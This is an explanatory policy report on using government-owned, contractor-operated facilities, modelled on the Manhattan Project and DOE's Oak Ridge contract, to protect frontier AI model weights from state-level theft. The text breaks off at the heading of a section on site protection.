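# Government-Owned, Contractor-Operated Facilities as a Model for Secure Frontier AI Compute

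## What is a government-owned, contractor-operated facility, and why consider one for AI?

A government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) facility is a laboratory, factory or other site that a government owns and a private organization runs under contract. The government owns the land, buildings and equipment, and the contractor, known as the operator, supplies the managers and workforce. The United States built the atomic bomb this way during the Second World War. The Department of Energy (DOE), which inherited the wartime sites, still uses this arrangement for sixteen of its seventeen national laboratories, according to *Sandia’s Government Owned/Contractor Operated heritage*, a short account by Sandia National Laboratories, one of the sixteen.

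The arrangement has begun to interest people who work on AI security. The private companies that train the most capable AI models are targets for foreign intelligence services. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda that draws on more than 20 specialists, argues that no company can keep out the best-resourced of those services without government help. It names DOE and its laboratories as a natural place to start, since the laboratories already protect nuclear material and secrets.

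### Ownership, security and daily control

People often confuse three questions about a facility: who owns it, who is responsible for its security, and who decides what happens in it each day. The US government combines the answers in three standard ways.

| Arrangement | Who owns the site and equipment | Who is responsible for security | Who runs the daily work | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-owned, government-operated | The government | The government | Federal employees | National Energy Technology Laboratory, the one DOE laboratory that is not a GOCO |
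| Government-owned, contractor-operated | The government | The government sets the requirements and the operator carries out most of them | The operator's managers and staff | Sandia National Laboratories |
| Contractor-owned, contractor-operated | The company | The company, under government rules if it does classified work | The company | A defense manufacturer building weapons in its own plant |

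Sandia has continued operating as ownership of its operator passed from Western Electric to Lockheed Martin and then to Honeywell. According to the laboratory, the government decides the areas of work, and the operator carries out that work using its own business methods. The operator also employs and manages the scientists.

Ownership only partly determines who controls a facility's security. A private company that wants classified contracts has to obtain a facility clearance and then protect its own building according to the government's rules. A government could therefore take over much of the protection of an AI company's data center without buying it, or buy the data center and leave most of the protection to the company. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, belong in the table's last row today because they own or rent their data centers and largely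 set their own security policy.

### What a thief would want from an AI company

A frontier training cluster is the set of linked AI chips used to train a frontier model, together with the buildings, power supply and network that keep the chips working as one machine. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the computing side of an AI data center into four zones. The computing zone holds the chips, with very fast links between chips in the same rack and a second high-speed network between racks. The storage zone holds training data and models. Users log in through the access zone, and administrators schedule jobs and monitor the system from the management zone. The system regularly exchanges data with the outside, which gives an intruder several points to attack.

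Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model.

If a thief steals one chip, the developer will notice and can buy another. The thief gains very little, because training a leading model takes so much computation. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites an estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took thousands of GPU-years, meaning thousands of years of work for a single chip. A thief who copies the weights gets the product of all that work, along with the benefit of the data and research behind it. The developer still has the original, so nothing is visibly missing, and nobody can retrieve the copy. RAND counted at least one such leak by 2024, arguably two, involving models that were among the most capable of their time.

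Using the stolen copy costs little. RAND put the price of inference (running a trained model to answer requests) at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models process, while the reported cost of training GPT-4 was $78 million. Both figures are now old, and Gekker and colleagues put the investment behind a set of frontier weights in the billions. The thief also avoids whatever filters and monitoring the developer placed on the model.

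Frontier model weights take up terabytes, so a developer can slow their theft by limiting the speed of connections out of the room that holds them. At one megabyte per second, a two-terabyte file would take about 23 days to copy out. The research knowledge behind a model, the subject of RAND's follow-up report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, is harder to confine. It sits in source code, documents and people's heads, and a researcher could pass some of it on in a brief conversation, which no network limit would stop.

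### Five levels of security

RAND, a nonprofit research organization, interviewed 32 specialists, listed 38 ways to steal model weights, and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5). Each level specifies the kind of attacker a system should be able to defeat.

- SL1: amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers.
- SL2: professional hackers making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort.
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates, and insiders such as a disgruntled employee.
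- SL4: the standard operations of leading state hacking groups, which the top states can mount more than a hundred times a year.
- SL5: the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

RAND words its definitions more cautiously at higher security levels. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. The SL5 benchmark calls for a completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, protection equivalent to that for Top Secret compartmented information, and eight independent layers of defense. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable and expected it to require help from the national security community. Its interviewees disagreed deeply about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder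 a top-priority state operation.

Gekker and colleagues estimate that developers can reach SL3 in about one year and SL4 in two to three years with private investment. They say SL5 would take at least five years and require active support from national security agencies.

These are expert judgments, and their source matters a little. Gekker works for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers and governments and could profit if its clients followed the recommendations. He and his colleagues disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers check the paper for bias. Two of his co-authors, Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav, also helped write the 2024 RAND report, so the two documents' agreement on the need for government help is weaker evidence than it looks.

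The companies' progress so far suggests that one year for SL3 may be optimistic. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, a co-lead of the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that helps developers prepare for the top level, guessed that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. They may still not have reached SL3 nineteen months later. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a Financial Times report of December 4, 2026, in which two people familiar with the matter placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify the report, and Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But in its own risk report from August, Anthropic described sophisticated insiders, and states using novel chains of attack, as outside the scope of its current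 safeguards, and added that no frontier developer does better.

### What a company cannot supply for itself

Gekker and colleagues think several functions belong to governments alone. A government can designate and operate a secure site with classified protections, and its counterintelligence services can detect and respond to infiltration by another state. It can set security rules that apply to all competing companies. It can also deal with foreign governments, which a company cannot do on its own behalf. Government hackers have offensive tools and secret intelligence about threats, so they can test a developer's defenses against attacks that private testers would struggle to reproduce.

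Vetting is a less clear-cut case. An ordinary commercial background check covers criminal records and past employment. Government investigators examine a person's finances, foreign contacts, travel and drug use, and a false answer can carry legal penalties. Companies could copy parts of this method, though without the government's legal powers. Gekker and colleagues cite a case that shows the need for vetting, in which a court found a former Google engineer guilty of taking thousands of pages of the company's confidential AI material, including custom hardware designs, to help China.

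Each further layer of protection also costs a company much more than the last, while the main benefit, a lower risk to national security, goes to the whole country. A developer that paid for SL5 by itself would be paying mostly for other people's benefit, and its rivals might not spend the same.

Most of this help does not depend on who owns the building. An agency can share intelligence with a private data center, test its defenses, vet its staff and subsidize its guards. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. A government could accept that argument without owning any chips. The classified site is the function best suited to government ownership, and it is where a GOCO arrangement would add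 the most.

### Where the standards stand in late 2026

The most detailed attempt to describe an SL5 facility is the task force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in March as a preliminary draft, version 0.1. The standard is designed for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The cluster would run on a network with no outside connection, and the weights would stay in enclaves inside it, each within a single building. Only approved and digitally signed code could run in the enclaves, and a physical limit on bandwidth would keep the weights from leaving even if other defenses failed. The buildings would follow an adapted version of the construction rules for rooms where US agencies handle intelligence secrets.

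In other respects the draft replaces the government with the company. The company's own security chief would accredit the building, and a five-tier private vetting scheme would replace security clearances. Thiergart and colleagues regard that scheme as the closest feasible private substitute, but they list as an open question whether it is good enough or the government has to be involved. They are less certain about this than Gekker and colleagues.

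The two groups also differ on timing. The task force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, with the ability to activate it within six months of deciding to. Gekker and colleagues' five-year estimate, published in the summer of 2026, would mean 2031. The task force chose its date out of concern that a rival state would badly want to steal the models of a developer close to automating AI research. Its draft concentrates on the work that takes longest, such as construction and chip design, because that work can't be done at short notice. The team is prototyping mock SL5 data centers with frontier developers, according to a profile of one member by MATS, a research training program.

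NIST's guidance is narrower. Guo and Tomlinson's draft, published in July 2026, responds to the call in the White House's AI Action Plan for technical standards for high-security AI data centers, but it covers only the computing environment. NIST intends to address the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling controls, the supply chain and staff in related work. Public comment on the draft closed on September 25. The guidance is voluntary for private organizations.

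DOE and its operators have managed perimeters, buildings and staff together at the national laboratories for decades. A GOCO cluster would apply the same arrangement to AI. The government would own the site and set its security requirements, and a private operator would employ the researchers and run the work. The question is whether this division would supply what a developer cannot supply for itself, without the state having to develop AI on its own.

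## Why did the Manhattan Project have private companies run government plants?

The Manhattan Project, the Army program that built the atomic bomb, began placing contracts in 1942. By then the Army had spent two years hiring companies to run government-owned ammunition factories. In the 1930s it had relied on six old arsenals, of which only Frankford Arsenal made military ammunition for rifles and machine guns. *The World War II Ordnance Department's Government-Owned Contractor-Operated (GOCO) Industrial Facilities* (Shaffer, Crown and Eliason, 1996) reports that the reserve of .30-caliber rounds shrank from about a billion in 1919 to little more than half a billion in early 1940. That summer the government shipped 138 million of them to Britain. American companies made cartridges for hunters and police, but the law barred the Army from buying from them unless they undercut Frankford's price.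 None could, so they received no military orders in the 1930s.

Congress appropriated $1.8 billion for defense projects in June 1940. In July the Army's Ordnance Department signed its first GOCO contract with DuPont, a chemical company that had long made explosives, for a smokeless powder factory in Indiana. By December the War Department was building 22 such plants. *Rethinking Governance of the Army's Arsenals and Ammunition Plants* (Hix, Pint and colleagues, 2003) counts 77 plants in 26 states by the end of the program.

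Hix and colleagues also explain why the Army owned the plants and let companies run them. The Army estimated that its arsenals, even after expansion, could make less than 5 percent of what it would need in a war, and it expected private firms to adapt faster than the government. Industry did not own enough suitable property, and nobody in the country was yet using many of the necessary processes. The Army also assumed that no company would pay for new plants, because it expected the country to return to a small peacetime army that bought little ammunition. The Army was wrong about this. The United States kept large forces after 1945, private arms manufacturing became a permanent business, and by 2003 the Army had only eleven GOCO ammunition plants left.

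The government was also short of people who knew how to set up and run a factory. Remington, a DuPont subsidiary, operated the Lake City small-arms ammunition plant in Missouri. Ordnance officers had met with Remington as early as 1936 to plan for an emergency, and together they drew up model plant layouts, staffing estimates and lists of machine tools. In 1940 the Army asked Remington to recommend a site for the new plant. The company borrowed DuPont's engineers, studied 13 cities and inspected sites around Kansas City before the Army had signed a contract. It then earned a fee on every thousand rounds. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, thought that in a capitalist country "you have to let business make money out of the process."

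### Why DuPont hesitated over Hanford

The bomb program needed the same kind of help to make a much less familiar product, plutonium, which was one of the two materials that could fuel a bomb. Plutonium barely exists in nature, but a nuclear reactor makes it by exposing uranium to neutrons. The University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory ran the first reactor in December 1942, at 0.2 kilowatts. Making a gram of plutonium a day would take 500 to 1,500 kilowatts, and the Army wanted to produce it on a large scale. The chemists who had to extract the plutonium from tons of uranium had so far experimented with half a milligram. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account that the government released in August 1945, Smyth wrote that no sane engineer would attempt such a jump in one step in peacetime.

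General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer in charge of the project, had inherited one contractor, Stone and Webster, for all the construction. By October 1942 the work was clearly too complicated and spread out for one company, and Groves turned to DuPont for the plutonium plants. DuPont was used to designing, building and operating large chemical works itself, so it could take a process from design to production without handing it to another company.

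DuPont did not want the job because it already had about as much war work as it could handle and nuclear physics was outside its field. It also worried about the dangers. Isegoria's blog post *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example of the luminous watch-dial* takes its title from a passage in Groves's memoir about women who painted watch dials with radium paint around the time of the First World War, many of whom later fell ill or died. Critics had also accused DuPont of profiteering in that war, and according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history on the Atomic Archive website, the company was still smarting from the charge.

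Groves answered with a military case, which Isegoria also quotes. He argued that Germany or Japan might soon produce plutonium or enriched uranium, that the only defense against an atomic weapon was the enemy's fear of retaliation in kind, and that a bomb ready in time would save tens of thousands of American lives. He added that President Roosevelt, Stimson and the Army's chief of staff shared his view of the project's importance. Crawford Greenewalt, who became DuPont's link with the Chicago scientists and later its president, recalled in an account by the Nuclear Museum that after the President's assurance "it became a question of patriotic duty." Groves wrote that DuPont's directors approved the work without looking at the secret papers in front of them.

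### The one-dollar contract

According to Smyth, the resulting contract required the government to reimburse all of DuPont's costs, including a share of the company's general overhead, which certified public accountants audited. DuPont had to return any part of the overhead allowance that it did not spend. Its fee was one dollar, which Groves said the contract included only for legal reasons. DuPont, which had previously been accused of profiteering, had itself insisted on working without profit.

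DuPont also refused any patent rights, so whatever its engineers invented at Hanford belonged to the government. In return, it asked only for the greatest possible protection against losses. Nobody could estimate what an accident at a plutonium plant might cost, and no insurer had any experience of one. The government agreed to carry that risk. DuPont thus gave up the possible gains along with the possible losses, and contributed its staff and management methods.

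The government eventually paid the dollar, but accounts differ on when. Groves recalled that DuPont received it soon after Japan's surrender, and that government auditors then asked for 33 cents back because the contract had not run its full term. Time's *How to Make a Buck* (1950) reports that the government paid only that year, after a long delay in terminating the contract.

Responsibility for the technical work was harder to settle than money. DuPont wanted full charge of the plutonium work at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where it was to build a pilot plant, and Groves welcomed the demand. But the company was reluctant to take responsibility for whether the reactor designs were sound, because they relied on physics it did not know. The University of Chicago therefore did the basic research, proposed the essential parts of the process, and reviewed and approved DuPont's final designs. The university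 also ended up operating the pilot plant, with many engineers on loan from DuPont. These engineers supplied industrial experience that the scientists lacked, and some were training for Hanford.

### What DuPont built, and how fast

Groves decided at the end of 1942 that Oak Ridge was too close to population centers for the full-sized reactors. He chose a thinly settled stretch of the Columbia River in Washington State, with cold water for cooling and a major power line nearby. Colonel Franklin Matthias, the Army officer in charge of the site, had orders to buy half a million acres. When landowners took the Army to court over its offers, Matthias settled with them to save time, according to *The Manhattan Project*.

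Construction at Hanford began before the legal paperwork was complete. DuPont started work in December 1942 under an informal letter of agreement. *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford* dates the document that described the whole plant to the following September, when construction had been under way for six months. The document covered three reactors, a uranium fuel factory and two huge chemical plants to extract the plutonium.

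The official construction history by the Manhattan District (1946), the Army organization that ran the project, describes what DuPont had to manage at Hanford. Recruiters hired 94,307 people. Many soon left, and the turnover threatened to delay the plant until the Army and DuPont improved housing and recreation in the construction camp. DuPont issued about 47,000 purchase orders, while the government issued about 7,200, mostly for items it could get faster than a company could. An Army engineer's office on the site handled priorities for scarce materials, coordinated purchases and drew on surplus stocks from other agencies.

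DuPont's engineers also changed the reactor's coolant from helium gas to water. The Chicago physicists had first chosen helium, and DuPont initially accepted it, but a leak of high-pressure radioactive gas would be dangerous, and the large blowers that helium required were hard to get quickly. A group of the physicists under Eugene Wigner had been working on water cooling. Smyth reported general agreement by 1945 that water had been the wise choice.

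A second change probably saved months. The physicists had designed for about 1,500 fuel channels, but DuPont's engineers, who were used to leaving a margin for surprises, insisted on 2,004. When the first reactor started in September 1944, it soon lost power and shut down because a fission product was absorbing the neutrons that kept the reaction going. The crew overcame the effect by loading more uranium into the spare channels. Hanford's plutonium went into the test bomb of July 1945 and the bomb dropped on Nagasaki in August.

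DuPont had told the government from the start that it would leave the bomb business after the war, and in September 1946 General Electric replaced it at Hanford. In return, General Electric wanted a place in the coming atomic power industry, and the government agreed to build it a nuclear laboratory in Schenectady, New York, near the company's main research center. DuPont returned in 1950, when it agreed to build the government's new plant for hydrogen bomb materials, again for one dollar, with all costs reimbursed and all patents going to the government. Greenewalt, by then DuPont's president, described the plant to its 122,000 stockholders only as "new production facilities for atomic materials."

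### Oak Ridge and Los Alamos

DuPont's terms were unusual even within the Manhattan Project. The other main industrial operators took a fee.

| Operator | What it ran | Payment beyond its costs | After the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont | Plutonium production at Hanford | One dollar | Left in 1946 |
| Tennessee Eastman, a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak | Y-12 at Oak Ridge, which enriched uranium with magnets | A monthly fee | Left in 1947 |
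| Union Carbide | K-25 at Oak Ridge, which enriched uranium by forcing a gas through porous barriers | A monthly fee | Took over Y-12 as well and stayed until 1984 |
| University of California | Los Alamos, which designed and assembled the bombs | An allowance for overhead, no profit | Remained the sole operator until 2006 |

Each industrial operator brought experience from a related business. Tennessee Eastman had run large chemical plants for its parent company's film business, and Union Carbide knew how to handle gases on an industrial scale. When an operator left, the government still owned the plant and most of the workforce stayed, so the government could change companies without stopping production.

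The University of California had a more limited role. Sandia National Laboratories traces the GOCO model for research laboratories to the university's contract at Los Alamos, but in practice the university handled payroll and purchasing while J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, took orders from Groves. At first, the Army did not tell the university's officers what the laboratory was for.

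Groves and Oppenheimer originally planned to make the Los Alamos scientists Army officers. Several of the physicists they most wanted objected, fearing that military rank would get in the way of scientific argument, and the Army agreed to let them work as civilians on a university contract. In *GOCO History in DOE*, W. Kenneth Davis, a former deputy secretary of energy, argues that even in wartime it would have been nearly impossible to recruit the necessary managers, scientists and engineers as government employees, and that trying would have slowed the work. Los Alamos supports his claim about scientists, but the evidence about managers is weaker, since Groves hired whole companies and never tested whether their staff would have joined individually.

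### Who ran security

The Army ran security itself. Groves set up an intelligence and security organization within the Manhattan District to investigate employees, trace leaks and place undercover agents among the workers. At Los Alamos it also read mail and listened to telephone calls. The operators carried out the Army's rules inside their plants, where they issued badges, locked up documents and employed many of the guards. Military police patrolled the wider site.

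Groves relied most of all on compartmentalization. Each person learned only what the job required, so a worker who talked or spied could give away only a fragment of the project. Scientists at one site needed permission to discuss their work with scientists at another. Each contractor knew its own plant but little about the rest of the project. At Y-12, young women, many of them just out of high school, turned knobs to keep dial needles in the right range, and their supervisors never told them that the machines were separating uranium.

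Los Alamos was the main exception. Oppenheimer persuaded Groves that the bomb's designers had to be able to discuss one another's problems, so the laboratory held open meetings for its scientific staff behind the fence. In exchange the scientists accepted isolation, censored mail and limits on travel. (Soviet agents still obtained the bomb's design from inside the laboratory.)

Compartmentalization could also be dangerous. Late in the war, the physicist Emilio Segrè visited Oak Ridge from Los Alamos and found workers storing enriched uranium in ways that risked an accidental chain reaction. The workers didn't know of the danger because of the security rules. Los Alamos then sent another physicist, Richard Feynman, to explain enough of the science for them to store the uranium safely.

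### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

These arrangements depended on wartime contracts and the Army's wartime powers, and Congress had to decide what would replace them. After a long argument over whether the military or civilians should control atomic energy, it passed the Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed in August 1946. On January 1, 1947, the Atomic Energy Commission, a new civilian agency, took over the Manhattan Project's sites and contracts.

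The act gave the commission ownership of all fissionable material in the country (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and of nearly every facility that could produce it in quantity. A company could still run a plant like Hanford for the government but could no longer own one. The Senate committee responsible for the bill explained that it permitted management contracts to reconcile this monopoly with free enterprise and to use "the skill and experience of American industry" (quoted in Department of Energy, 2007).

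The act also created a legal category of secret information called Restricted Data. It covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, unless the commission had declassified it. Unlike ordinary government secrets, which an official must classify, Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. The law therefore applies immediately to a new idea about weapon design that a contractor's employee has. The act required the FBI to investigate contractors' employees before they could see Restricted Data. The heaviest penalty for passing it on with intent to injure the United States was death. Congress thus replaced much of the Army's wartime authority over operators' staff with criminal law.

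Congress later loosened the ownership rules, letting companies own power reactors under license from 1954 and nuclear fuel from 1964. But the government kept the weapons plants and laboratories, and the Restricted Data classification remains in force. In the late 1950s Congress also wrote DuPont's demand for protection against losses into general law by promising to indemnify the commission's contractors for nuclear accidents.

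In 1951, the commission compared its dealings with operators to those between "industrial companies and their branch offices." It set the objectives, kept control of security, safety and spending, and claimed full access to information about the work. The operator was expected to use its own initiative in everything else. The Department of Energy's guide describes this arrangement as the direct predecessor of the management-and-operating contract, under which one contractor now runs a whole laboratory or plant.

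### Why companies kept saying yes

The act could require the government to own the plants but could not make anyone run them. Three features of the wartime terms survived into peacetime and made them easy for a company to accept. The government was the only customer for plutonium and bombs, so an operator lost no sales by following its orders. Public money paid for everything, including mistakes. No private plutonium industry existed, so no company had to hand over its plants or watch a competitor learn its methods at public expense. DuPont had no nuclear patents or customers to protect in 1942, which is partly why it lost so little by giving up the patents from its project work.

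Ammunition production shows how much these conditions matter. Private companies later built their own arms factories, and the Army's GOCO plants became a small part of a mostly private industry. Frontier AI is more like ammunition than plutonium, because its developers already own valuable models and sell millions of customers access to them.

The companies' wartime willingness to run government facilities did not last. DuPont had agreed because the President thought the bomb might decide the war. By 1947, DuPont, Tennessee Eastman and Monsanto, which had run the Oak Ridge research laboratory after the University of Chicago, had all left or were leaving. The government had the same problem with Sandia, which began as the branch of Los Alamos that turned bomb designs into weapons the armed forces could use. Davis writes that in 1948 the University of California declined to keep running it.

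The commission wanted AT&T to run Sandia. AT&T was the national telephone company, and its subsidiaries included a leading research laboratory, Bell Labs, and a large manufacturer, Western Electric. In May 1949 Truman wrote to AT&T's president, Leroy Wilson, to ask him to take on Sandia as a service to the nation. The Justice Department had sued AT&T that January to separate Western Electric from the rest of the company. Wilson pointed out that the government was trying to break up the same combination of research and manufacturing that it now wanted at Sandia, but he accepted. Western Electric took over in November through a new subsidiary, Sandia Corporation, and AT&T ran the laboratory without profit or fee until 1993.

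## How does a national laboratory contract divide ownership, security and control?

Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee grew out of the pilot plant where DuPont's engineers trained for Hanford. It is now a large DOE science laboratory with a research reactor, a neutron source and a supercomputing center. UT-Battelle has operated it since April 2000. The University of Tennessee and Battelle Memorial Institute, a nonprofit research organization, set up the company only to run the laboratory.

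Oak Ridge National Laboratory publishes its contract, so anyone can check what the operator gives up and what it keeps. The laboratory's *Contract with the Department of Energy* (2023) describes the work, the fees and the special terms, and its *Section I* (2024) adds 267 pages of standard clauses. DOE and the operator, UT-Battelle, change the text often, and the version on the laboratory's web page, *ORNL Prime Contract*, runs up to modification number 1,331, from April 2024.

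An agency can't use a management-and-operating contract whenever it likes. The Department of Energy's *DOE Management and Operating Contracts Guide* (2025) lists four conditions from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for most federal purchasing:

- The work needs facilities that the government owns or controls, for example for reasons of national defense or because no company will use its own.
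- The government needs an unusually close relationship with the operator's staff on matters such as security, safety and cost.
- The work is largely separate from the operator's other business.
- The work is long-term and central to the agency's mission.

The head of the agency must personally approve each contract, and DOE is the only agency that has ever used this power. DOE's rules for these contracts, Part 970 of its acquisition regulations, cover subjects ranging from patents to overtime. The third condition would be awkward for a frontier developer that hoped to sell the models it trained at the site.

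### What the government owns

UT-Battelle, the operator, maintains buildings that the government owns or leases, and it needs DOE's approval to acquire or dispose of any real estate. When it buys equipment and charges it directly to the contract, ownership passes straight from the seller to the government, so UT-Battelle never owns the laboratory's supercomputers, even if its staff chose and ordered them. It may use government property only for the contract's work, and it can serve outside customers only under agreements that DOE approves.

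If equipment breaks or disappears, the government normally bears the loss. Under the property clause in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's contract, the operator pays only if its senior managers acted in bad faith, failed to follow written instructions to protect the property, or neglected the system for tracking it. In those cases, the operator owes the cost of repair or the item's market value.

The government also owns the records that the work produces. UT-Battelle owns its personnel files, its lawyers' advice and its correspondence with its parent organizations, but DOE may inspect and copy those. DOE's standard data clause gives the government ownership of technical data and software that the operator first produces under the contract, although the operator can ask permission to claim copyright.

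The rule for inventions is different. DuPont gave up every patent from its work at Hanford, but in 1980 Congress passed the Bayh-Dole Act, which lets universities, nonprofits and small businesses claim the inventions they make with federal money. DOE can still keep inventions from its weapons and naval propulsion programs.

### How the operator is paid

The Department of Energy reimburses the operator's allowable costs as they arise. According to the department's guide, operators write checks on a special bank account, and the Treasury covers them overnight. An operator can therefore run a very large laboratory with almost no capital of its own.

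UT-Battelle could earn a fee of up to $14.9 million a year on top of its costs between October 2020 and September 2024, all of it dependent on performance. The maximum had been about $7 million in the contract's early years. Fees at other laboratories are of a similar size. The University of California's fee for running Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory rose from $7.3 million to $10.9 million a year in its latest extension. DOE's rules are meant to keep these fees low. Officials must first decide whether a laboratory's operator should receive a fee at all. If they pay one, it can't exceed 75 percent of what the same formula would allow at a site that isn't a laboratory.

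HigherGov's *Definitive Contract DEAC0500OR22725*, an entry in a commercial database of federal contracts, puts the Oak Ridge contract's total value at up to $39.6 billion over 30 years and five months. That averages about $1.3 billion a year, and the recent maximum fee is little more than 1 percent of that amount. A university or research institute may find that fee worthwhile, but a company that earns billions of dollars from its models would need another reason to take the job.

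The operator's risk is small too. UT-Battelle's two parent organizations guarantee that it will perform the contract, and each is liable for the whole obligation. But because UT-Battelle is a nonprofit, its contract to run Oak Ridge National Laboratory caps its annual liability for certain lawsuits and property losses at 1.25 times the maximum fee, or about $18.6 million at the 2020–2024 rate. The government pays anything above that.

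### How DOE judges the operator

A DOE site office in Oak Ridge manages the contract. Only its contracting officer can add work, change the terms or waive a requirement. A separate representative handles technical matters but can't alter the contract. These offices are small compared with what they supervise. DOE itself has about 14,000 employees, while its management-and-operating contractors have about 100,000.

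Each year DOE and UT-Battelle agree on goals and measures. If they can't agree, the contracting officer decides. After the year ends, UT-Battelle may submit an assessment of its own work, and a DOE field manager then determines how much of the fee it has earned. UT-Battelle cannot recover an unearned award fee the following year. The evaluation also affects oversight, since DOE may conduct fewer reviews, or none, in areas of work that meet expectations and conducts more where results are poor.

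An operator that performs well can stay for decades. UT-Battelle won the laboratory in a competition in 1999, and DOE extended the contract for five years at a time in 2005, 2010, 2015 and 2020. HigherGov's figure for the contract's length implies another extension, to about March 2030. Brookhaven National Laboratory's contract was also extended by five years, to January 2030. At some other laboratories, good evaluations earn the operator extra years, up to 20 in total. DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts*, an older listing, shows two contracts from the 1960s, at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and the SLAC accelerator laboratory in California, that DOE had never opened to competition.

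DOE says it prefers open competition for operating contracts, but it decides case by case, weighing the current operator's record, the likely gains from a new operator and how disruptive a change would be. Oak Ridge is also a federally funded research and development center, a privately run research body with a long-term government sponsor. DOE must therefore review at least every five years whether it still needs the laboratory.

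DOE can order UT-Battelle to stop work for up to 30 days before the contract expires, or reassign part of the work to another contractor or to federal employees. In an emergency that threatens people or the environment, any DOE employee can stop the work. UT-Battelle also has an unusual right to leave the contract on 60 days' notice if DOE names a new "sensitive" foreign country and the resulting restrictions would seriously interfere with UT-Battelle's policies or work.

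### Who decides what happens in the laboratory

Under the Atomic Energy Commission's principle, which still holds on paper, the government decides what to do and the operator decides how to do it. The Department of Energy's guide quotes *United States v. New Mexico*, a 1982 case in which the Supreme Court found that the operators had "substantial autonomy" even though the government gave them general direction. The case was about whether New Mexico could tax the operators, and the court allowed it because they were not part of the government.

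The contract applies the principle through a yearly budget cycle. Before each fiscal year, DOE tells UT-Battelle what it wants from its programs. UT-Battelle responds with proposed projects, cost estimates and a schedule. The two sides negotiate, but if they cannot agree, the contracting officer can impose the terms. UT-Battelle may not start work or spend money until DOE authorizes it.

DOE can also intervene during the year. Its technical representative may move effort from one area to another or tell the operator to pursue a particular line of inquiry. These instructions must be in writing and can't add to the contract's scope, cost or duration. If UT-Battelle thinks an instruction breaks those limits, it must not act on it and must tell the contracting officer within five working days. The officer must reply within 30 days if the instruction stands, or within a reasonable time if the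 contract needs changing or UT-Battelle should ignore the instruction. UT-Battelle also normally needs approval to replace certain senior managers.

The government also influences how the operator works through DOE directives, the department's standing orders on subjects such as security, safety and accounting. A list attached to the contract names the directives UT-Battelle must follow, and the contracting officer can generally add to it at any time without the operator's consent. DOE must first notify UT-Battelle, which then has 30 days to report how the change would affect its costs, schedule and technical work. DOE must announce its decision at least 30 days before the change takes effect. For health, safety and environmental rules, the operator can also propose standards suited to the hazards of the work, which replace the general ones if DOE approves them.

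This clause would matter a great deal for AI because methods of stealing model weights change quickly, and it would let the government raise security requirements within a couple of months without negotiating a new contract. But each failure at one laboratory also gives DOE a reason to add another rule for all of them.

### The dispute over oversight

Review panels have complained for decades that DOE tells its operators how to do their work. In 1995 a task force under Robert Galvin, a former chief executive of Motorola, criticized DOE and Congress for micromanaging the laboratories and proposed handing them to a nonprofit corporation, which the government never did. In 2014 a congressional panel under Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral, examined the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for nuclear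 weapons. It found that federal officials were checking individual transactions when they should have been judging results. The panel thought performance fees had worsened relations and recommended fixed fees.

A year later, the Commission to Review the Effectiveness of the National Energy Laboratories counted more than 50 earlier reports on the laboratories over four decades that made much the same criticisms. It urged DOE to return to setting goals and letting the operators choose the methods, and asked the laboratories to be more open with DOE in exchange. It found that DOE had healthier relations with the science laboratories, which include Oak Ridge, than with the weapons laboratories.

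According to DOE's guide, the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, and others criticized the department from the late 1980s for failing to hold operators accountable. By then, decades of weapons production had left serious contamination at several sites. DOE tightened its control with a 1991 rule that made operators liable for negligence and a wider reform of its contracts in 1994. It later cut the number of management-and-operating contracts from about 52 to 29, partly because it wanted different terms for cleaning up old sites. It also rewrote much of the 1991 rule, and under its contracts operators now lose some or all of their fee for specified failures.

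A 2012 break-in at Y-12, the nuclear weapons plant near the laboratory, supports the case for close supervision. Three protesters reached the outside of a uranium store. DOE's inspector general found that federal officials at the site had known about a backlog of broken security equipment but had left the problem to the operator because the policy at the time discouraged them from intervening.

Both complaints can be true, because DOE can burden an operator with paperwork and still fail to ensure the cameras work. A government that hired an AI company would do better to spend its effort testing the defenses than approving each procedure.

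The contract addresses this through a "contractor assurance system". UT-Battelle's board runs a program of self-assessments, outside reviews and performance measures, and gives DOE access to the results. DOE then supervises more or less closely depending on how well it thinks the program works. This saves both sides effort, but DOE relies on the operator to find and report its own failures, so DOE still needs enough of its own staff to check.

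Recent reform has so far left the basic arrangement unchanged. In April 2025, President Trump ordered a rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation to remove provisions that were neither required by law nor essential. DOE's guide, whose first version is dated December 2025, still bases these contracts on the same part of the regulation and lists DOE directives among their special features.

### Who protects the site

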